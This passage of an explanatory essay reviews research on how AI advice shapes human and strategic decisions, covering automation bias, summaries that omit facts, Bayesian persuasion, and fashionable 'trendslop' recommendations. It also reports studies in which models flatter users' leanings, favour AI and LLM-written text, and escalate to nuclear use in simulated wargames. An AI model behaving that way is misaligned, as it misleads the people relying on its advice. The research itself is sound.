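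Even this chatbot was useful on average. If people kept using it the same way, it would raise their overall accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender", and they accept that deferring to a better system can be the best policy. Their measure is rather blunt, though, because they count everyone who consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer as having surrendered, including anyone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

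The second experiment, with 485 people, tested time pressure. Almost half had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had no limit. On one puzzle without the chatbot, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the limit cut accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. Hurried people who got correct advice therefore did much better than unhurried people who got none.

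Time pressure did not make people consult the chatbot more often, and they followed its wrong answers at nearly the same rate, 72.3% against 74.6%. But they were less likely to reject a wrong answer and find the right one. When Shaw and Nave pooled the three experiments, people did this in 19.7% of the cases where they had consulted a faulty chatbot, compared with 6.2% under time pressure.

In the third experiment, 238 of 450 participants received 20 cents for each right answer, a chance to win $20, and immediate feedback on each answer. The others received none of these. Together, the incentives and feedback raised the rejection rate for the chatbot's wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3%. Participants who received them also followed right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

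Accuracy with a faulty chatbot was 45.5% among people given financial incentives and feedback, compared with 30.7% in the other group. But accuracy on the one puzzle they solved alone was also higher, at 64.2% compared with 42.4%. The faulty chatbot therefore left people with incentives and feedback about 19 points below their unaided accuracy, compared with 12 points in the other group. Each person solved only one puzzle unaided, so the larger gap may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the harm shrank. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the incentives from that of the feedback.

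### Why one study reports 9% and another 80%

The two studies' results look much closer when both use the same denominators. In the table, the puzzle figures come from Shaw and Nave's first experiment, and those marked "about" are calculated from the published rates.

| Measure | Cadets, aircraft | Public, aircraft | Laboratory participants, puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed, as a share of all trials with AI available | 3.9% | 9.0% | about 21% |
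| Wrong advice followed, as a share of trials where the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% | about 42% |
| Wrong advice followed, as a share of trials where people consulted an AI that was wrong | – | – | 79.8% |
| Right answers lost per 100 trials where the AI was wrong | about 8 | about 18 | about 14 |

The last row is the closest measure of effective influence. An aircraft was either friendly or hostile, so anyone who switched to wrong advice gave up a right answer. For the puzzles, the loss is the difference in accuracy between people with a faulty chatbot and people without one. By this measure, members of the public in the aircraft study did slightly worse than the people who were said to have surrendered to a chatbot.

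The rest of the difference probably comes from how the experiments worked. Kahn and colleagues made everyone commit to an answer before seeing any advice, while Shaw and Nave's participants could open the chatbot before thinking about the puzzle. *Judge first, then ask* varied only this order in an experiment with 150 people. Those who judged first were nearly twice as likely as those who saw the advice first to be right when the AI was wrong, but they did worse when it was right.

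How often people follow AI advice also depends on whether they chose to ask for it. In the aircraft study the advice appeared without a request, but the 79.8% covers only people who had decided to ask, and they tended to trust AI more. In Shaw and Nave's second and third experiments, participants who used the chatbot at most once performed about as well as people without it. Liu and Sinchaisri also found that some players never sought the personal AI's advice when getting it took an extra step. A planning department has both kinds of advice, since analysts choose whether to open a chatbot but every director receives the AI-assisted board paper.

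The tasks also differed in how easily people could catch a mistake. Participants in the aircraft study could compare the picture with a guide to three features, whereas the faulty chatbot gave answers that most people find plausible until they do the arithmetic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

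### Doctors and AI advice

Results for experienced professionals vary almost as widely. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with predictions from a working AI model, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown.

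Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, an expert who had been right at first was wrong after seeing a wrong prediction. In 29, an expert who had been wrong at first was right after seeing a right prediction. So although the AI made estimates more accurate on average, it seems to have moved slightly more of them to the wrong side of 25% than to the right side. The same could happen when a planner uses a forecast to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether demand justifies a factory.

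In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. The AI's weights may be somewhat too high, because experts can change their minds when they look at an image a second time, and no group repeated the task without AI. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

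The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists in which Dratsch and colleagues found far larger effects. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

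The pathologists' 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so part of the contrast again comes from how the rates were calculated. But the radiologists had also just seen the system get ten cases in a row right, which is how people normally come to trust software. Experience partly protected both groups, but these doctors had years of practice at a narrow, repeated task. Few executives have made the same strategic choice often enough to gain that kind of experience.

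### Advice without an answer key

Most strategic planning has no known right answer, so the four outcomes reduce to two, following the advice or not following it. An observer can see that the device maker's board followed the AI's recommendation to buy the Polish distributor, but can't tell whether this was correct use or automation bias.

Weight of advice can still be measured when nobody knows the right answer. If directors wrote down their own estimates of Brazilian demand before reading the forecast, the company could calculate how far each of them moved, but not whether they moved too far. *Beyond Black Boxes*, the study of managers and the food-waste start-up, dealt with the same problem by measuring changes in belief and having experts rate the strategies. On average, the experts rated the strategies of managers with the general chatbot modestly higher. These ratings are useful evidence,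 but experts can also prefer a plan that would fail.

The experiments show that people often accept wrong advice even when they could check it in seconds, and there is no obvious reason why this tendency should disappear when checking takes months or is impossible. The effect could be larger or smaller in strategic planning. Directors have days to think, colleagues who may object and their own reputations at stake, and many already hold firm views. On the other hand, the measure that helped most in Shaw and Nave's experiments included immediate feedback on every answer, which boards rarely get. The figures of 9%, 42% and 80% should therefore not be used as estimates of how much bad strategic advice leaders will accept.

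Strategists can also say that they don't know yet and ask for more work, which most of these tasks didn't allow. AI advice may make them less likely to do so. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), researchers gave people wrong advice and let them decline to answer. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, the share who said they didn't know fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it, and accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. The equivalent for a board would be approving one of the plans in front of it when it should have sent them all back.

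Researchers are beginning to test how leaders respond to AI advice. The registered trial *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* aims to recruit at least 200 people with formal leadership responsibility and give them three cases that call for managerial judgment under uncertainty. It will test whether advice on earlier cases affects how participants judge a later one.

Even that design begins with a case someone has already written. In the aircraft and puzzle experiments, the researchers also set the question and showed every participant the same picture or text, so the AI could mislead people only by giving a wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues note that they could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a system never alerted them. An AI system that prepares a board paper can cause such errors by leaving out, for example, a rival's new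 product.

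## Which facts and options reach the planner

An AI system can steer a plan without recommending anything, because the planner has to choose from the facts and options the system passes on. Suppose the medical device maker collects 60 reports on foreign markets from sales agents, consultants and lawyers. An AI system condenses them to two pages, cuts twenty possible plans to three and ranks those three. The directors choose freely among the three. The system has discarded facts and plans along the way, but the directors can't easily notice, since every sentence they read may be true.

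### From sixty reports to a ranked list

Suppose only one of 60 reports, from an agent in São Paulo, warns that Brazilian hospitals pay their suppliers nine months late. A summary of the points most reports share will probably omit the warning, although it may matter more to a company short of cash than anything in the other 59. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how 18 LLMs summarised 3,000 opinions on ten public questions and found that the summaries tended to under-represent minority views.

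Summaries can also change the overall impression a text gives. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM output changed the sentiment of the original in 26% of cases and favoured the earlier parts of a text in 10%. The study tested mostly small models, along with GPT-3.5, which is now old, so current systems may do better.

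The software needs a rule to cut twenty plans to three. If the rule is a maximum initial cost of €5 million, the directors never see a joint venture costing €5.1 million or learn that it missed the limit by only 2%, though they might gladly have found another €100,000.

Some rules are harder to spot because nobody wrote them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) simulated employers that use an LLM to pick four candidates for interview from ten résumés. Five résumés had summaries written by people, and the other five had the same content rewritten by the same LLM. The rewritten résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. A head office that screens its divisions' proposals with an LLM might favour divisions that used the same model to write them.

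Ranking hides how close the plans are and how much each aim counts. Suppose the software scores two of the plans out of ten for growth and for safety:

| Plan | Growth | Safety | Total if both count equally | Total if growth counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the Polish distributor | 5 | 9 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Build the Brazilian factory | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 7.0 |

The order reverses once growth gets more than about 56% of the weight. Directors who care most about growth may see Poland at the top and never learn how the software weighted the two aims.

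Planners may also misread the absence of a warning. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied clinicians using an AI system that withheld its prediction in some cases. This limited the harm from wrong predictions, but the clinicians missed more patients who needed treatment, perhaps because some took a withheld prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A planner could likewise assume that a supplier is safe when the software shows no warning only because it has no data on that supplier.

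To find an omission, a director would have to compare the board paper with the 60 reports, which is the work the company bought the system to avoid. A director who knows a missing fact could still supply it, but may not give it enough weight. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 people screened résumés with an LLM that lacked one piece of information they had. Those who could read the LLM's reasoning trusted the LLM more and relied less on what only they knew. A convincing explanation of the shortlist could therefore make a director less likely to mention the late-paying hospitals.

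### How an honest adviser can double the approvals

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how far someone can steer a decision just by choosing what the decision-maker will learn. They assume she is "Bayesian", meaning that she updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. Their example has a prosecutor and a judge, but the same numbers fit a board considering new ventures.

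The board thinks each venture has a 30% chance of being sound, and it approves any venture it thinks has at least a 50% chance. With no further information, it rejects them all. If an assessment always showed correctly whether a venture was sound, the board would approve 30% of them.

Now suppose an adviser wants as many approvals as possible and can design the assessment, for instance by choosing which customers to interview and which risks to examine. The adviser designs one that labels every sound venture "promising", along with three in seven of the unsound ones. Out of 100 ventures, the results are:

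| | "Promising" | "Unpromising" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Unsound | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

When the board hears "promising", it works out the chance that the venture is sound:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

A labelled venture has a 50% chance of being sound, which just meets the board's standard, so the board approves all 60, although only 30 are sound. The adviser has reported every result truthfully, but the method gives the same label to the sound ventures and to as many unsound ones as the standard allows. If one more unsound venture got the label, the chance would fall to 30 in 61, or 49%, and the board would approve nothing.

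This advice does not make the board right more often. The board would have been right about 70 of the 100 ventures if it had rejected them all. With the adviser, it is also right about 70: 30 of the ventures it approves and all 40 that it rejects.

The result depends on several assumptions. The board and the adviser start from the same 30% estimate, and the board knows how the assessment works. The adviser can't alter or hide the assessment's outcome once it is known. The final assumption, that the board approves when the chance is exactly 50%, matters little because labelling 29 unsound ventures "promising" instead of 30 would raise the chance to almost 51%.

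A stricter board is harder to persuade. The highest approval rate the adviser can achieve is the starting chance divided by the required chance, so a board that required 75% would approve at most 40% of ventures. Robertson extends the courtroom example to a loss-averse judge, who minds convicting an innocent person more than she values a correct verdict, and finds that persuasion becomes less effective. If she gives a wrongful conviction twice the weight of a correct verdict, she also requires a 75% chance of guilt to convict.

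When AI provides the assessment, the example's least realistic assumption is that the board knows how the assessment works. Few directors know what rules a summary or shortlist has followed. This makes them easier to steer, because the board's knowledge is what holds approvals down to 60% in the example. A board that wrongly believed "promising" meant an 80% chance would approve every venture with that label, however many were unsound.

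The arithmetic doesn't depend on the adviser's motives. Software with loose criteria might pass every sound venture and three in seven unsound ones because nobody built a better test, and the board would approve the same 60. An accidental filter is unlikely to match the board's threshold so exactly, but it can still bias the board's decisions.

Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, describe an apparently unintended bias toward fake reviews in Amazon's AI summaries. Amazon's system finds the keywords that appear most often in a product's reviews, then measures sentiment only in the reviews that mention them. Fake reviews are longer, more positive and more alike than genuine ones, so they are more likely to contain the common keywords and have more influence on the summary.

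After Amazon introduced the summaries in August 2023, products more likely to have fake reviews rose by around 20% in the sales rankings compared with other products. Products that Amazon sells itself, which rarely have fake reviews, fell by around 10%. Zhai and Ching had to infer which products had fake reviews, so their evidence on sales is less certain than their account of the mechanism. The same mechanism could affect a planning summary if ten regional offices copied optimistic wording from one consultant's template while an eleventh wrote its own account.

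### Experiments on AI summaries

Several experiments have measured whether AI summaries change what readers want to do. Alessa and colleagues asked 70 people to read either original product reviews or LLM summaries of them. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading the original. The published abstract calls this "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms. The researchers chose summaries that had drastically changed the tone of the review, for example from negative to positive, so the result doesn't show the effect of a typical summary.

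*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined the order in which people read AI summaries and customer reviews. The researchers showed 278 people the Amazon descriptions of a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags, followed by either an AI summary and then four customer reviews, or the reviews and then the summary. They had edited the summaries to be clearly positive or negative. After each step, participants rated the product and their likelihood of buying it for a friend on five-point scales.

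On average, a summary moved people's opinion of the product 0.64 points in the summary's direction and their likelihood of buying by 0.61, though in about half of cases it changed nothing. The study's estimates imply that opinion shifted about 0.9 points when the summary came before the reviews and 0.4 when it came after. Among summaries that came first, negative ones shifted opinion by about 1.5 points, the largest effect, and positive ones by 0.3. Part of that gap may be because people already liked the products after reading the sellers' descriptions, so their ratings had more room to fall than to rise.

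The customer reviews had about the same influence whether they came before or after the summary, and when the two disagreed, people moved more towards the reviews. This is encouraging for planners who go on to read the original reports, but it does little to protect a board that reads only the summary. Participants also underestimated the summaries' influence. The summary outweighed the reviews in about 28% of cases, but people ranked it as more helpful in only 16%.

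In a larger experiment, reported in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health issues. Each page had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. Both kinds of summary moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. Summaries that stressed harms reduced support for related public policies by nearly as much, while those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on support, though the difference between these two results could be due to chance. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes, but not on policy support.

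These experiments measured what people said they thought or would do, and actions may be harder to change. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 people, some of whom talked with ChatGPT or another person about how much of a real lottery prize to donate. Neither kind of conversation changed what they did with the money. But this result may not extend from conversations about one's own generosity to summaries of unfamiliar facts, because people probably have firmer views about giving than about a camera they have just seen.

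The experiments suggest that in strategic planning, too, a one-sided summary can sway readers who have no strong view, especially if they read it first. Many directors hold firm views, which may make them harder to sway. But unlike shoppers, who can scroll down to the reviews in seconds, directors may never see the reports behind a board paper.

### The triage trap

Military staffs often sort information by urgency or threat, and software can do this much faster than people. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that such sorting can pre-empt a commander's judgment. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which the commander at least sees the other possible targets. In the triage trap, the software shows only one target, and the commander can do little more than approve or refuse it. Training officers to be more sceptical of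 recommendations would help with automation bias, but even a sceptical officer can't consider a target, or an alternative to striking, that the software never showed.

Talbert's main contemporary example is Lavender, an Israeli targeting system. According to press reports that Talbert calls politically contested, operators spent little time reviewing the targets it proposed. Talbert acknowledges that an older example fits less well. In 2003, American crews of Patriot air-defence missiles trusted automated classifications over conflicting human observations, which contributed to two friendly aircraft being shot down. This was automation bias, because the crews had the conflicting evidence but gave it too little weight.

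A training exercise that Talbert took part in shows how people can discover an omission. An AI system was monitoring a hotel's cameras for a role-player from the opposing team, who left by a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. The system ranked that camera's feed below others with more confident matches. An analyst rewound the footage only after another sensor suggested that the role-player had left, and then recognised the person's uneven walk. The analyst could correct the ranking because the original recording still existed and the other sensor had prompted a second look.

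Targeting is a much narrower task than strategy and usually allows far less time, but in both, a ranking by threat already contains a judgment about what matters. A defence ministry that receives its problems in order of urgency will tend to spend its meetings on this month's border incident rather than on a shipbuilding shortage that will hurt in ten years. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) makes the related legal point that a system's output can affect how officers categorise a situation even when it doesn't formally classify anyone. Once a list of threats includes a neighbour's troop movements, staff may draft military responses before anyone has asked whether the movements are hostile.

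One reply is that human staffs have always filtered what leaders see. Talbert agrees that the problem is old and blames the software less than the institutions that reward speed. The persuaders in Kamenica and Gentzkow's paper, who include prosecutors, lobbyists and sellers, are all human too. A staff officer may leave out an option because it threatens her department's budget, a motive that software lacks. Since no leader sees everything, it makes sense to compare an AI filter with the staff it replaces.

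Human staff and software each have advantages in choosing which reports reach a commander. A commander can ask an officer what she left out and why, and ten officers will probably leave out different things, whereas one system that serves a whole alliance may drop the same kind of report everywhere. But software can keep a complete list of what it removed and repeat the sorting under another rule within minutes, which a human staff can rarely do, though this only helps if somebody asks for the list.

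The other reply is that AI can add options as well as remove them. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied six intensive-care teams and asked 25 physicians to think aloud while treating difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians saw several kinds of AI-derived information, such as unusual features of a case and what other doctors had done. Some of it led them to consider alternative treatments. Across 30 tasks in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people moved towards the considerations an AI raised in conversation and became more accurate on the tasks with objective answers.

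How much AI widens the range of options depends on what it tends to suggest, including any preference for certain strategies. *DOCKET* (2026) compared LLM feedback on proposed US regulations with comments from the public. Industry groups wrote mainly about costs, unions about safety and law firms about legal authority, and no single group raised every concern. Procedure accounted for 60% of the LLMs' points, compared with 16% of people's points. Fewer than 1% of the LLMs' points drew on experience. A planning team that relied on an LLM alone for objections to the Brazilian factory might get many about permits and consultation but none about hospitals that pay nine months late.

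## What AI models tend to recommend

When LLMs raised objections to proposed US regulations, most of their points concerned procedure. This is an example of a default leaning, a kind of answer that a model gives more often than others when the request leaves the matter open. If the medical device maker's staff ask for a growth plan and describe the company in two lines, much of the plan will come from the model's defaults. Defaults aren't always faults, just as a doctor who suspects a cold before a rare fever is usually right. The doctor's habit does harm only if the doctor sticks with the first guess despite symptoms that should change the diagnosis.

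### Where the leanings come from

A model first learns by predicting text, so ideas that appear often and favourably in that text tend to come up in its answers. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect this affects advice on nuclear strategy. The public literature is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to end a limited nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also overstate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on opponents believing them. The doubts officials express in private rarely reach the training text.

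*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes what may be a simpler case of the same thing. In its Napoleonic wargames, the AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game.

Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters tend to reward answers that look helpful and harmless, which can make a model more cautious and also more agreeable. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's first leaning.

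The wording of the request also matters. Asking for the "most promising" option "right now" invites a fashionable answer, and swapping the order of two options can change which one the model recommends. Developers keep most details of their training private, so outsiders can rarely tell how much each influence contributes, and most explanations of particular leanings are hypotheses.

### Business strategy and "trendslop"

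Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, gave seven models seven either-or choices that managers face:

- explore new markets or exploit the existing business
- centralise or decentralise
- favour short-term or long-term performance
- compete or collaborate
- innovate radically or in small steps
- differentiate (sell something distinctive at a higher price) or commoditise (sell a standard product at low cost)
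- automate work or augment it (use technology to help the staff do it)

Each model answered each question 50 times. On most questions, nearly all the models leaned the same way. They overwhelmingly recommended differentiation over low cost, consistently preferred augmentation to automation, and favoured the long term however urgent the company's situation was. The models showed real differences only on the choice between exploring and exploiting. The researchers call the tendency to recommend whatever is fashionable "trendslop".

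The researchers also tested whether better prompts would change the recommendations. In over 15,000 trials on ChatGPT, they reversed the options, told the model that it was the manager, demanded a list of pros and cons, or promised a reward for success. On the questions about differentiation and augmentation, none of these changes made the favoured answer even 2% less likely. On the other five questions, the answers moved by 22% on average, sometimes towards the favoured answer and sometimes away from it. Most of that movement came from the order of the options, since reversing them made the favoured answer 19% less likely. Whoever types the question therefore influences the recommendation by putting one option first, probably without knowing it.

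In another 15,000 trials, ChatGPT received one-line or detailed descriptions of banks, hospitals, start-ups, multinationals and non-profit organisations. This context shifted the share of favoured answers by only 11% on average, again in both directions. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, attributes 15,000 simulations to all seven models, but both large sets of trials used ChatGPT alone. The other six models may respond better or worse to context than ChatGPT did.

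Romasanta and colleagues treat an even split between the two options as neutral. That standard is doubtful, because if most companies do better with a distinctive product, a good adviser will usually recommend one. The researchers point out that Walmart and Costco grew huge on low costs, which shows that competing on cost can work but not how often it does. They had no record of which option would have succeeded, so they couldn't count the model's mistakes.

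The weak effect of context is more troubling than the lean itself. Suppose product differentiation is right for 60 companies in 100, and a model recommends it to 95% of companies whatever their circumstances. The model will be right for 59 of the 100 (57 that should differentiate and 2 that shouldn't), but a company that receives the advice still has a 60% chance that differentiation suits it, the same as before it asked. Its directors have learned nothing about their own company from the recommendation, although the text around it may mention their products, rivals and home market.

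The models' preference for long-term options could be expensive for the device maker. A factory in Brazil may well be the better investment over fifteen years, but if hospitals there pay nine months late, the company could run out of cash in the second year.

When the researchers let ChatGPT answer freely, it often recommended both options, such as low cost and differentiation. They call this the "hybrid trap", because the two strategies need different skills and a company that attempts both may do neither well. A manager who asks an open question may therefore get fewer one-sided answers than the researchers saw in the first experiment, and more compromises that avoid the choice.

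Romasanta and colleagues blame the training text, in which "differentiation" and "collaboration" have pleasant associations while "commoditisation" and "hierarchy" sound outdated. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### A lean towards AI itself

Where records exist, researchers can check whether a model's answers reflect bias or an accurate view of the world. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) did this for recommendations and estimates that involve AI in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*. They first asked 11 models 100 questions, such as which five investment sectors or start-up ideas were best, without comparing the answers with records. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, with an average rank of 1.2 when it appeared. It was in almost every list of start-ups and fields of study, 61% of career lists and 41% of investment lists.

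Nobody knows how often AI should appear in such lists, and its inclusion may be justified. The questions also asked for the top or most promising options at present, and Trabelsi and colleagues cite parallel research in which this wording made models recommend AI more often.

The researchers could check the models' answers against real salaries in their other two experiments. From US labour records, they matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 other jobs in the same occupation, state, industry, year and official wage level, then asked the models to estimate the salaries. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. In a further test on 495 matched pairs, the researchers swapped only the job titles. An AI title raised the estimate by about 10%, whereas the AI jobs in those pairs actually paid only 2.7% more.

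In the last experiment, the models overestimated how many qualifications AI degree programmes awarded by about 28% more than they did for similar computing programmes (95% confidence interval 13% to 46%). All 11 models erred in the same direction in both experiments.

This is better evidence of error than the business study provides, though it concerns salaries and student numbers rather than strategy. The researchers also turned off or minimised the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, and gave the models no access to search. A planning team would probably use both and might get better estimates. If the lean carries over to strategy, it could mislead the device maker twice, first by putting an AI diagnosis product at the top of the list of options and then by inflating the forecast meant to test that idea.

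### Models as leaders in simulated crises

Research on war and crisis planning has mostly tested models in the role of leader. A 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues established this approach. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), eight AI "nation agents" chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days, and all five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear use. A policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, adds that the only model not trained on human feedback escalated the most. That fits the idea that such training encourages caution, but a single model is weak evidence.

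In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate tournament of 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

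The first three columns of results below are shares of each model's games. The last two columns leave out games that a model played against itself.

| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
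| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use. Payne counts every move at or above that level, and some of the higher levels are threats, so the share of games in which a side fired a nuclear weapon may be lower. All-out war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 never chose it but reached it twice when the game's simulated accidents raised its moves to a higher level. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

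GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between games. Without a deadline, it usually stopped at nuclear posturing and lost to both rivals, but with one it reached the tactical nuclear level every time and won most of its games. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. Unlike a due date for a board paper, the deadlines also made a losing position final, which gives the loser a reason to gamble.

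Payne suggests that training on human ratings gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. Panda and Reddie reverse the hypothesis, describing it as an explanation of why models escalate.

The game's rules are an obvious alternative explanation for so much escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gains enough territory wins outright. A side that shows restraint therefore tends to lose, so a model that tracks the score has a reason to escalate.

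League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ran into this problem in their own wargame. Two AI-run nuclear states with a border dispute found ways out of the crisis, and did so again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when the researchers instructed that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their design also differed from Payne's in having players write their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so they don't claim to know which difference mattered.

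Payne's models behaved differently under the same rules, though, so the rules can't be the whole explanation. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. When Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7.

Panda and Reddie object to reading any of these games as a forecast of war. They say that wargames exist to study how people judge and argue under pressure, and that a game between models gives information only about models. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) supports their caution. In that wargame about NATO's defence of the Arctic, an AI played Russia and at times behaved too rationally to reflect the psychology of real leaders or the instability of their politics.

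Models looked less extreme in simulations that compared them with students. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and menus of actions that groups of MBA students had used in four crisis exercises, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Both students and models chose more severe actions in the second round, while the models' explanations emphasized stability and de-escalation. A planner who judged a recommendation by its tone could therefore miss how severe the action was.

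The fall in agreement is hard to interpret because the wildfire exercise, where models and students agreed most, had no second round. The published prompt also requires both rounds in a single reply, so the models apparently chose their second moves without the first-round results that the students had discussed.

### Models as advisers to leaders

A planning staff would ask a model for a recommendation rather than put it in command. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* comes closer to testing that use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight models what a given state should do, varying the state and the wording. Each model answered every version five times, for about 380,000 answers in total.

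In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and each model recommended actual use in less than 2% of its answers. GPT-5.2, which almost never advised nuclear use in this study, was also tested in Payne's, where it escalated to nuclear use in every game with a deadline. Its behavior as a player is therefore a poor predictor of its advice.

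The advice depended heavily on which state was asking. Averaged across the models, 31% of recommendations were nuclear when the state was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, because states have different doctrines and some do threaten early nuclear use. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a nuclear strike raised the share by up to 8 percentage points, but the increase was clear for only three models.

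The recommendations also varied when a model was asked the same crisis question five times. All five answers matched only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the options between runs, which may account for some of this. A ministry that asked only once would not see that the answer might change.

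A model that is cautious about one subject may not be cautious about another. Almost every answer advised states against acquiring nuclear weapons, and Gemini recommended no escalation in most of its crisis answers. But on arms control, GLM and Gemini advised against cooperating about 70% of the time. The multiple-choice format probably exaggerates this reluctance. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers. Each time, they proposed conditional cooperation, a normal diplomatic position that the original options left out.

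Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so their results can't show whether the models are more or less warlike than human advisers. *Artificial Instinct* (National Security Institute, 2024) reports one such comparison, from an earlier wargame held in December 2023. A human team playing the US National Security Council in a Taiwan crisis used proactive and sometimes aggressive tactics, while the AI's recommendations were consistently more reactive and defensive. This was a single wargame with the AI of that time, but it is a counterexample to the claim that AI advice always escalates.

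Neither study measured how leaders choose after reading the advice. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) cites pre-LLM evidence from Emery (2021) that computer assistance in wargames can lead to more rational play but also to more nuclear use. If that holds for LLMs, their assistance could change human decisions even when the model doesn't lean towards escalation. European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* proposes experimental wargames to test how decision-support AI affects nuclear crises.

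### When many organisations ask the same few models

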